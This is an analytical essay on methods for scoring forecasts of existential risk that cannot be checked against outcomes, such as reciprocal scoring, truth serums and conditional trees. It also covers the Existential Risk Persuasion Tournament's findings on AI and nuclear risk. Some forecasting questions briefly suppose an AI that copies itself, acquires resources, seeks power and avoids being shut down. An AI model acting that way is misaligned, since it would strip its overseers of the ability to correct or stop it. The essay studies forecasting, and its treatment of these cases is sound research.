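Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, argue that honest effort can be an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster gains by changing their answer alone. They imagine asking Anna, Bob and Charlie how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. The three forecasters win a prize only if they all give the same answer. It is an equilibrium for all three to say 500 million, but also for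 all three to say 100 million or zero, because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize.

Now suppose Anna always does the work, and Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group does. They can win only by doing the work too, so 500 million is the only equilibrium. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, one people can choose without talking because each expects the others to choose it. But the argument also assumes that everyone who works hard arrives at the same number, and people who have studied AI risk for years give estimates that differ by far more than a factor of ten.

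The rules are meant to prevent easier ways of winning. To prevent collusion, organisers can keep team membership anonymous, use more than two teams, or compare each forecast with that of a randomly chosen person on another team. To discourage everyone from settling on an obvious round number, they can require visible contributions to team discussions and have judges rate the reasoning. They recruit superforecasters partly to reduce the risk that forecasters will guess the other group's prejudices and copy them.

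Private information is a harder problem for schemes that pay forecasters to agree. Suppose everyone starts from a 1% chance of disaster, and each forecaster separately checks for a warning sign. The sign appears half the time if a disaster is coming and 5% of the time if not. A forecaster who sees it should raise their estimate to 9.2%, but should expect only about 9% of the others to have seen it and the others' honest reports to average 1.3%. If payment depends on matching one other person, the best report is therefore 1.3%. If the others reason in the same way, all the reports move towards the starting 1%. Karger and colleagues cite a 2014 proof by Waggoner and Chen that paying people to agree brings out only their common knowledge.

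Their remedy is to use large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of discovering an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A forecaster who finds the article can therefore safely use it. The remedy works less well for an argument that the others will read and dismiss.

Karger and colleagues also give a formal model in which forecasters care partly about the truth and partly about matching the others, and each does best by reporting their own evidence. The model assumes that forecasters have no shared starting estimate, so each person's evidence is the best guide both to the truth and to what the others will say. If everyone starts from 1%, as in the warning-sign example, a forecaster's best guess about the truth differs from their best guess about what the others will say.

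### Paying both groups for the same mistake

Suppose a catastrophe has a 3% chance of happening, but both groups give too much weight to the fact that it has never happened. Their median forecasts are 0.5% and 0.6%. Each forecaster receives $100, minus $10 times the square of the gap, in percentage points, between their forecast and the other group's median.

A member of the first group who says 0.5% misses the target by 0.1 percentage points and receives $99.90. A colleague who works out the right answer and reports 3% misses by 2.4 points and receives $42.40. The organiser sees two independent groups in close agreement and may take this as confirmation. The error could persist even if every forecaster privately came to believe 3%, because nobody who expected the others to keep saying 0.5% would gain by being the first to report 3%.

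In their 2022 plan for existential-risk tournaments, Karger and colleagues acknowledge that teams may agree on a wrong answer because they share misconceptions. The same doubt applies to the XPT, where people who were better at predicting other forecasters' answers (called intersubjective accuracy) tended to give lower risk estimates.

### The 2021 experiments

Karger and colleagues ran two studies. In the first, 1,284 people recruited online in early June 2021 answered ten questions about 30 June. The questions covered COVID-19 cases, deaths and vaccinations, oil and share prices, temperatures in New York and Sydney, and the number of earthquakes worldwide. For each quantity, participants gave a median and four other percentiles. (A 5th percentile is a number that the outcome has only a 5% chance of falling below.)

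The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. They offered the Brier group $100 prizes for the forecasts closest to the real outcomes, and the reciprocal group the same prizes for the forecasts closest to those of a superforecaster panel. The control group entered a lottery that ignored accuracy. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions. The table gives each group's typical error relative to the control group's average error, in standard deviations, with more negative numbers better:

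| Group | People | Error of median forecasts | Error of all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the median forecasts, reciprocal scoring beat the control (p = 0.001) and did not differ significantly from Brier scoring (p = 0.40). On all five percentiles together, Brier scoring did somewhat better than reciprocal scoring (p = 0.03). This second result is hard to interpret because the researchers added up the squared distances between the outcome and each percentile. A forecaster would minimise that total by giving the same number five times, so the measure penalises people for reporting their uncertainty. The Brier group's typical ranges were narrower on eight of the ten questions and equally wide on the other two, which may explain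 its lead.

A more serious limitation is that only one group was predicting the other. The reciprocal group tried to match the superforecasters, who were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary people forecast well when they predict the answers of forecasters who are rewarded for accuracy, but it doesn't show what happens when both groups are rewarded only for predicting each other.

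The second study did use two groups that predicted each other. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters spent two weeks estimating US COVID-19 deaths, first with no change in policy and then under each of 13 policies or policy bundles. The teams couldn't communicate, but their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Both favoured a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order. Later research supported some of the rankings, such as the small benefit of banning only large gatherings, but gave weaker support to stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy.

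The forecasts of total deaths could be checked, and they were too low. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021, the forecasters gave a median of about 110,000 and a 95th percentile of 300,000, but the count had already reached 317,000 by 29 September. A forecaster who had foreseen these higher death tolls would very probably have earned less than colleagues who hadn't. But no comparison group was paid for accuracy on the actual outcomes, so the study can't show whether reciprocal scoring made the error worse.

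In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and the other seven said they sometimes had not. Those seven put the average difference between their reports and their beliefs at about 15%. The most common reason was that they thought their own team's median, even if inaccurate, was a good guide to the other team's. The rules were supposed to discourage forecasters from relying on this obvious focal number.

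### Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Each person gives an answer and also estimates what share of the group will give each answer. Part of the payment rewards accurate estimates. The rest is:

ln(actual share giving this answer / average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean. Suppose 30% of a panel put the chance of a catastrophe above 1%, and everyone had predicted that 20% would do so. Each panelist in that 30% scores ln(0.30/0.20) ≈ 0.41, and each of the others scores ln(0.70/0.80) ≈ −0.13.

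The Bayesian truth serum rewards honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. A worried forecaster expects worry to be more common than the rest of the panel predicts, even if she expects to be in the minority. The proof assumes a large panel whose members start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed and draw the same conclusions when they hold the same opinion. Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which the method made answers to online surveys more honest. It does not make answers more accurate. If the whole panel has read the same misleading study, the method rewards people for honestly reporting a mistaken belief.

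### Surrogate scoring rules

Another approach is to score forecasts against an imperfect substitute for the outcome and then correct for its errors. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, suppose the organiser has a proxy, such as a panel's verdict on whether an event happened. Let e₁ be the chance that the proxy is "no" when the truth is "yes", and e₀ the chance that it is "yes" when the truth is "no". Write S(yes) and S(no) for the ordinary scores that a forecast would get under each outcome. The surrogate scores are:

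If the proxy is "yes": [(1 − e₀) × S(yes) − e₁ × S(no)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

If the proxy is "no": [(1 − e₁) × S(no) − e₀ × S(yes)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

Suppose the proxy misses 20% of real events and reports an event in 10% of cases where none happened. A forecast of 70% gets an adjusted Brier penalty of −0.024 when the proxy is "yes" and 0.547 when it is "no". If the event really happened, these average 0.8 × (−0.024) + 0.2 × 0.547 = 0.09, which is the ordinary Brier penalty. The proxy's errors cancel on average, so forecasters still do best by reporting their true beliefs.

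For rare events, this correction requires many more questions and almost perfect knowledge of the proxy's error rates. If the true probability is 1%, the same proxy's false "yes" verdicts outnumber its true ones by about 12 to 1. Under the Brier score, telling a forecast of 1% from one of 0.1% takes about 1,950 questions with real outcomes, but about 38,500 with this proxy. If the proxy's false-alarm rate is 10% but the organiser thinks it is 9%, a forecaster who believes the probability is 1% gets the best expected score by reporting 2.4%. If the organiser thinks it is 11%, the best report is zero.

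When there is no outside proxy for the outcome, Liu and Chen use another participant's report as the proxy and estimate its error rates from how often participants agree across many tasks. This requires that participants' mistakes are independent given the true answer, and that each participant has the same error rates on every task. The organiser must also know whether "yes" or "no" is more often the true answer. If participants all make the same mistake, the independence assumption fails and the method counts the mistake as accuracy.

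On seven sets of human judgements, surrogate scores ranked people much as the true scores did. They also came close to participants' real Brier scores in a forecasting competition. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a project that used surrogate scores for scientific replication questions that would never resolve. All of these settings have many similar questions, which existential risk does not offer.

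### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, have forecasters take turns, with each one seeing all the earlier forecasts. After every turn the market has a fixed chance of closing. The final forecast, r, then serves as the outcome. A forecaster who moved the market from q₀ to q₁ receives:

r × ln(q₁/q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))

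Someone who raises the forecast from 1% to 2% gains 0.011 if the market closes at 3% and loses 0.003 if it closes at 1%. The last few forecasters get a flat fee because too little new information arrives after their turn for the final forecast to be a fair test of theirs.

This design addresses two temptations. If the final forecaster couldn't see earlier reports, people would shade theirs towards the shared starting estimate, as in the warning-sign example. If the final forecaster sees the reports, an earlier participant might exaggerate in order to pull the final forecast towards certainty, where agreement pays better. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that both temptations fade as more people with independent information join in between. Using the warning sign from before, their formula guarantees that the distortion is below 0.1 percentage points only once 52 such people have followed.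 (It is an upper bound, and the real distortion may be much smaller.)

The proof assumes that everyone shares the same starting beliefs, reasons perfectly, and has evidence that is independent given the truth. It would be hard to find 52 people with independent evidence about AI extinction, since most potential participants have read the same papers. Participants could also repeat the previous forecast, although they would earn nothing by doing so.

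*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) gives reasons to doubt the simpler idea of settling an ordinary market at its own closing price. If traders know that no real outcome will settle the market, it is a bubble. One team settled a market on scientific replications this way because the replications were taking too long, but the participants had thought they were betting on real results. Their good forecasts therefore don't show how people trade when they know that only the price matters.

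There is little evidence on how people behave under any of these schemes. Srinivasan and colleagues describe earlier test results as mixed, and Liu and Chen cite an experiment in which participants settled on dishonest equilibria more often than on the honest one.

### Early indicators and conditional trees

The alternative is to score forecasts against real outcomes that arrive sooner. A conditional tree starts with a distant event, such as human extinction from AI by 2100, and works back to earlier events that would make it more or less likely. Forecasters estimate the probability of each earlier event and say how their forecast of the distant event would change if the earlier one happened.

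A good indicator would change forecasts considerably if it occurred, and is reasonably likely to occur. In their 2022 plan, Karger and colleagues suggest dividing the gap between the average forecasts with and without the indicator occurring by how much forecasters disagree within each case. A question about whether the Red Sox will win the World Series scores close to zero. But this ratio ignores how likely the indicator is. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise estimates of the risk of nuclear extinction, but it is so improbable that asking about it would almost never change a forecast.

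McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, use a measure that takes the indicator's probability into account. Let c be the probability of the indicator. Then:

Value of information = c × D(yes) + (1 − c) × D(no)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the forecaster's updated and original probabilities of the distant event, which equals the log score's excess loss. The value of information is therefore how much the forecaster expects their log score to improve from learning the answer. Dividing it by the improvement from learning the distant outcome itself gives a percentage of the maximum.

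For example, a forecaster might put the chance of extinction at 1%. An indicator that has a 10% chance of happening and would raise the estimate to 5% achieves about 9% of the maximum. An indicator that would raise the estimate to 50% but has only a 0.1% chance achieves about 3%.

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would change their minds on AI extinction, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters, who on average put the risk at 0.25%, then rated a selection of these along with ten popular AI questions from the platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Eleven experts, who averaged 16.8%, each rated a few. These are some of the scores, as a percentage of the maximum:

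| Indicator | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI accidentally kills over a million people by 2050 and the response is ineffective | 6.3% | not asked |
| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting or free movement by 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI by 2050 after it seeks power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| No demonstrably aligned general AI exists by 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

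Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For questions resolving later, the ratio was eleven, but the result was not statistically significant. Some advantage is unsurprising, since the researchers had mostly selected their own questions for informativeness, while platform users choose questions for many other reasons. The selection was also unreliable, since the top question in the table had failed an earlier screening round in which the superforecasters spent about a minute on each question.

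With so few raters, one person could change an average a lot, and the high score for the 2030 question about money and voting depended heavily on a single superforecaster. Several participants also struggled to make their probabilities consistent. Someone who gives extinction a 0.25% chance and a warning event a 6% chance can't consistently give extinction more than about a 4.2% chance if the warning event happens, because the chance of both happening can't exceed the 0.25% chance of extinction.

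The superforecasters estimated that even the best indicator would remove only about 6% of their uncertainty. They and the experts also disagreed about which indicators to watch. The experts would learn a great deal from a failure to align AI and the superforecasters almost nothing, so the same early result could leave their disagreement as large as before.

### How far the evidence reaches

The best evidence that reciprocal scoring produces accurate forecasts comes from ten questions that resolved within four weeks. They covered everyday quantities such as the oil price, and none involved the probability of a rare event. The researchers needed real outcomes to check the method, and the rare events it is meant for provide too few, which is also why track records are hard to build for them.

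Karger and colleagues expect reciprocal forecasts to lose accuracy more slowly than ordinary ones as the horizon lengthens, because people who will get feedback within days should be more careful than people who will wait 20 years. This is a projection, and they say nobody knows how fast the link to real outcomes weakens. They propose pairing every long-range question with a reciprocal one, then checking whether the reciprocal forecasts anticipate how ordinary forecasts change over the next year or two. This test would be useful, but it would compare forecasts with later forecasts rather than with outcomes.

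Conditional trees have no track record yet, since the first questions from the AI study resolve in 2030. McCaslin and colleagues point out that most research on forecasting accuracy covers horizons of up to two years. They cite work by Tetlock and others in which experts beat simple extrapolation over 25 years on some kinds of question but were much less accurate than over short periods.

When the 2030 questions resolve, researchers can see who predicted the indicators well and whether people change their minds as they said they would, but they can't check whether those changes are correct. A forecaster who says that a warning in 2030 would raise the risk of extinction from 1% to 5% is making one claim about 2030 and another about the rest of the century, and researchers can score only the first.

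## What did the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament find?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute combined several of these methods in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). From June to October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the chance that AI, nuclear war and other dangers would kill a large part or all of humanity by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The organisers paid them to forecast near-term events accurately, predict one another's forecasts and write persuasive explanations, but did not pay them for the long-run estimates that later made the news.

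### Design and payments

Ezra Karger, an economist who ran the tournament with Tetlock and others, describes it in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), a podcast interview. About 500 people applied, and the researchers used publications and work history to decide who counted as an expert. Participants then went through four stages:

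1. Each person forecast alone.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and everyone could revise their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts could argue with each other and revise again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and made its final changes.

The organisers spent about six months on definitions. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and counted any fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction. Every participant answered the questions about these risks, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions on subjects such as the cost of training the largest AI models. Participants wrote more than five million words explaining their answers.

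The recruitment call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, offered $2,000 to $10,000 depending on engagement and accuracy. The organisers rewarded three kinds of work:

| Payment | What it could encourage | What it could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Bonuses in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule | Care over questions that resolve by then, such as AI test results | Forecasts for 2050 or 2100 |
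| Rewards for predicting what superforecasters and experts would say | Knowledge of other people's views on long-run risks | Whether those views are right |
| Cash prizes for explanations, decided by teammates' votes | Clear and persuasive arguments | Whether the arguments led people towards the truth |

On the long-run questions, participants gave their own beliefs and separately predicted what superforecasters and experts would say. The headline figures are the participants' own beliefs, which earned them nothing. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, describes the long-run forecasts as incentivised through reciprocal scoring, but that is true only of the predictions about other people.

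The XPT asked for personal beliefs separately from predictions of other groups' forecasts, so participants could disagree with a group without losing money. Someone could predict that superforecasters would say 0.4%, earn the reward for being close, and still report a personal belief of 20%. A forecaster who gives only one number and is paid for matching another group can lose money by reporting a different belief. The drawback of the XPT's approach is that participants also lost no money for giving careless personal beliefs.

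The blogger Scott Alexander, in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), considers whether forecasters gave lower estimates because no one could collect a prize after extinction. That incentive is strong when forecasters earn money for accuracy, but there was no such payment here. Alexander also doubts that anyone would bother to adjust such small numbers. If humanity survives to 2100, a forecaster who said 0.4% will beat one who said 3% by only 0.026 on the log score, a likelihood ratio of about 1.03 to 1. Reputation could still have influenced the estimates, since some experts have built careers on the dangers they were assessing.

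### The estimates

These are the median forecasts at the end of the tournament. The expert figures for specific causes come from specialists in that field, about 30 of them in the case of AI:

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
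| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The two groups agreed on the risk of extinction from natural causes, where the historical and geological record gives a usable base rate. Karger takes this as evidence that the experts did not simply inflate every small probability. The groups differed by about a factor of eight on extinction from AI and from nuclear war, which have no such record.

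The ratio between the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts of AI extinction was even larger for earlier dates. For 2050, the experts said 1.1% and the superforecasters 0.03%, a ratio of 37. For 2030, they said 0.02% and 0.0001%, a ratio of 200. The 2030 question will resolve first, but it will hardly help show which group forecast better, because if humanity survives, their log scores will differ by only 0.0002.

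Both groups expected AI to advance quickly. Their median dates for an advanced AI system, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, were 2046 for the experts and 2060 for the superforecasters. They disagreed more about the consequences. AI experts gave a 25% chance that world economic output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

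A follow-up survey suggests that the superforecasters' small numbers were only loosely connected to their other beliefs. Those who answered had put AI extinction by 2100 at 0.225%, and raised this to 1% when told to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. For a single forecaster, those answers are consistent only if the chance of AGI by 2070 is at most 22.5%. That sits awkwardly with a median date of 2060 for advanced AI. The definitions differ, and medians from a group don't have to be consistent in the way one person's beliefs do, so this is a warning sign rather than proof of a mistake. (Question format may matter too, since members of the public gave far lower estimates when the institute asked for odds.)

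The two groups disagreed less about priorities than about probabilities. Hadshar and the institute report that both groups gave AI the largest share when dividing an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. The superforecasters put nuclear war first only when dividing $50 billion in an imagined world that was spending nothing on any of the risks.

### Four months of argument

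*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Forecasts of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 were a partial exception. The AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. This roughly halved the gap in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times at the start.

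Karger puts little weight even on this movement. The usual significance test assumes the forecasts are independent, but people on the same team influenced each other. News about AI safety during those months may also have reassured the experts, regardless of what their teammates said.

Some of the debates were unproductive. Karger recalls an expert citing the risk estimates of the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replying that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. In other debates, a participant revised their forecast after someone pointed out a fact they had overlooked.

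Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that ideal reasoners' forecasts would have moved closer together. They suggest that participants instead looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions because they were less likely to be embarrassed by the result. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run.

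That pattern could also arise without motivated reasoning. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only after decades of progress should give extreme forecasts for 2100 and ordinary ones for 2024. The sceptics also had just as little to fear from being proved wrong about 2100, so motivated reasoning could have affected either side.

### Why the best predictors of others gave lower risks

Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. This held among superforecasters and among experts. For AI by 2100, the medians were:

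| Group | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| All AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Top fifth of AI experts at predicting others (5 people) | 3% | 0.24% |
| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Top fifth of superforecasters at predicting others (16 people) | 1.82% | 0.088% |

The reciprocal scoring results are a reason to give the lower estimates more weight if predicting people and predicting events require the same skill. Hadshar cites evidence that people who predict others well also tend to be accurate on short-range questions, but nobody has shown that this extends to questions decades away. Five AI experts are also a very small group.

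Familiarity may explain part of the result. Superforecasters did better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with each other for years, so they had an advantage unrelated to AI or nuclear weapons. Familiarity explains the difference between the groups better than it explains the same pattern among the experts.

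Another possibility is that people assume others think as they do. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other participants' long-run forecasts. Suppose the true median is 0.38%, and everyone guesses halfway, on a logarithmic scale, between that and their own belief. Someone who believes 10% will guess 1.9%, and someone who believes 0.01% will guess 0.06%. The first guess is five times too high and the second is six times too low, so the second is slightly worse as a ratio. But in percentage points, the first is off by 1.6 and the second by only 0.3. Any reward based on percentage points would then favour people with low estimates, whether or not they were right about the risk.

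### Who took part and who dropped out

The XPT experts were volunteers, and Karger calls them a convenience sample. According to a reader who quotes the full report in the comments on the institute's announcement, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective-altruism meetup. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the ways of doing the most good, and many of its members regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. The experts' estimates may therefore be higher than a typical specialist's, although Karger says they are similar to those in earlier surveys.

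Selection may also have narrowed the gap between experts and superforecasters. Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend months forecasting them. Three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the danger. If many people at both extremes stayed away, the two groups as a whole disagree more than the tournament participants did.

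About 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out. Karger thinks this did little harm to the overall estimates, because those who stayed did not change their forecasts much, but he thinks it is a serious problem when comparing forecasts from before and after the debate. In a later study of nuclear risk, the institute replaced the months of online discussion with a survey.

Participants who commented on the announcement said it was hard to stay interested. One spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, often waited more than a week for feedback, and by then had forgotten the details. That person's teammates, about a dozen in all, were mostly anonymous and often left hasty notes. Another participant called the tournament a drag at points and kept going partly out of commitment and partly for the money. The minimum pay of $2,000 for the minimum of three hours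 a week over 12 weeks came to about $56 an hour, which probably meant little to a senior AI researcher.

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that the organisers had spread the discussion over too many questions. McCluskey would have preferred to focus on a few, such as how suddenly AI might pass human ability. In an account quoted by Alexander, McCluskey says that none of the experts they met seemed to have substantial expertise in machine learning. Many superforecasters dismissed recent progress in AI as hype.

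Karger, who read the debates as they happened, agrees that their quality varied. Some were excellent, and some were like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand." Karger's defence is that no earlier study had got experts and superforecasters to do so much work on these questions. That seems fair, but the poor quality of some debates is still a plausible reason why so few people changed their minds.

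### The first resolved questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The institute reports the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

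However, the typical participant did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and these assumptions work well for both. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median was slightly more accurate than assuming no change, but it was no more accurate than extending current trends.

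Both groups badly underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
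| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' probabilities by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios. But all four came from AI progressing faster than either group expected, so they are closer to a single piece of evidence, which favours the experts' probabilities by perhaps between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

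The experts overestimated progress in climate technology by more than the superforecasters did. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the experts had forecast $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.60 million and 0.32 million. In these examples, expecting faster change made the experts more accurate than the superforecasters on AI and less accurate on climate. Two groups with equal overall accuracy can therefore differ greatly on the subject that matters most to a reader, and another mix of questions might have produced a clear winner.

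The institute also checked whether people who forecast the near future well gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With at most 169 participants, chance alone would often produce correlations of up to 0.15 in either direction, so a weak relationship could have gone unnoticed. The 38 questions also measured each person's skill imprecisely, which makes any real relationship look weaker.

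This result weakens the case for trusting the people who were best at predicting others. If their low risk estimates came from general forecasting skill, the participants with the most accurate short-run forecasts should have tended to give low estimates too. The result doesn't support the higher estimates either. Karger had expected a muddled result, because the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried had given very similar short-run forecasts. The events of 2024 therefore can't show which group is right about 2100.

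Even a strong correlation would have been weak evidence about whether 0.38% or 3% is the better forecast. Someone can be good at predicting test scores and hydrogen prices and still be unable to tell a 1-in-30 danger from a 1-in-300 one. Distinguishing the two forecasts with the log score takes about 390 independent questions whose true probability is 3%, by the same method as the earlier calculations. The tournament had a tenth as many resolved questions, and many of them were not about rare events.

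### A closer look at the disagreement over AI

Critics could still say that the participants never properly engaged with each other's arguments about AI. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested this with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and members of the effective-altruism community recommended the concerned experts.

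Over eight weeks, the sceptics and the concerned participants read background material, debated online and met on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the start, the sceptics' median forecast for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.10%, and the concerned group's was 25%. By the end, these were 0.12% and 20%, and many of those who had changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard.

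Poor engagement therefore probably doesn't explain most of the gap. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, and Karger sees no sign that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement. But the organisers had picked people for how strongly they disagreed, so they may have been unusually stubborn.

Different expectations about the next few years did not explain much of the disagreement either. Participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their estimates of the long-run risk. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group would worry less if it didn't happen.

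On average, participants expected one of the best cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between a typical pair. Several surprises in the same direction could have a larger effect, but the project did not measure this. Participants may also be wrong about how they would react to the news.

The two groups agreed more about the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Over the next 1,000 years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045.

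They disagreed about more than timing. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100, roughly 19 times their final estimate for existential catastrophe by then. So the sceptics must expect most of the harm to come later, or to stop short of an existential catastrophe. They also thought killing every human would remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and were more confident that society would respond to the danger in time.

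The institute attributes much of the remaining disagreement to differences in worldview. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust arguments with many steps. One reader of the institute's summary suggested a simpler explanation for this willingness. Anyone who predicts an unprecedented event has to explain how it would happen, while a sceptic can point to the historical record. The concerned group may therefore have relied on long arguments because of the position they were defending, and might reason differently about other subjects.

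## Can people be taught to give reliable tiny probabilities?

In the XPT, experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of eight on the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public the same question in two ways, the answers to the two versions differed by a factor of about 600,000.

### How the wording changes the answer

Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates and asked for their answers in percentages. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, it first showed people ten examples of probabilities. These included a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn becomes US president. It then asked people to fill in X so that there was a "1-in-X" chance of each risk. The medians were:

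| Extinction by 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for "1 in X" after the examples |
|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |
| Caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |

Under the first method, the typical respondent considered human extinction this century 15,000 times more likely than a given person's death by lightning, and under the second, 50 times less likely. At most one of these answers can be close to what people believed, and quite possibly they had no settled belief to measure.

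The follow-up gave examples of rare events and used odds instead of percentages, so it is unclear which change mattered. Examples such as the newborn president may have pulled the answers down. Percentages may also have pushed the first answers up, because people mostly see percentages between 1 and 99, whereas they see long odds in lotteries. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving one group the rare examples as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and another group odds for common events only, such as 1 in 6 for the roll of a die.

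Nobody knows whether experts and superforecasters would shift as much. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect, because most of the experts already had views on these risks and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a shift of three orders of magnitude, instead of nearly six, would lower the superforecasters' median for AI extinction from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000.

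The tournament's participants also had anchors, since the background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. Even so, among superforecasters who gave AI extinction by 2100 a probability above zero, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. Much of that spread is real disagreement, but some people probably typed a string of zeros just to mean "no".

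### Errors in both directions

Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, explains that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it. Forecasters in an extinction tournament have to think about such events, so the tournament may lead them to overweight the risks while trying to measure their beliefs.

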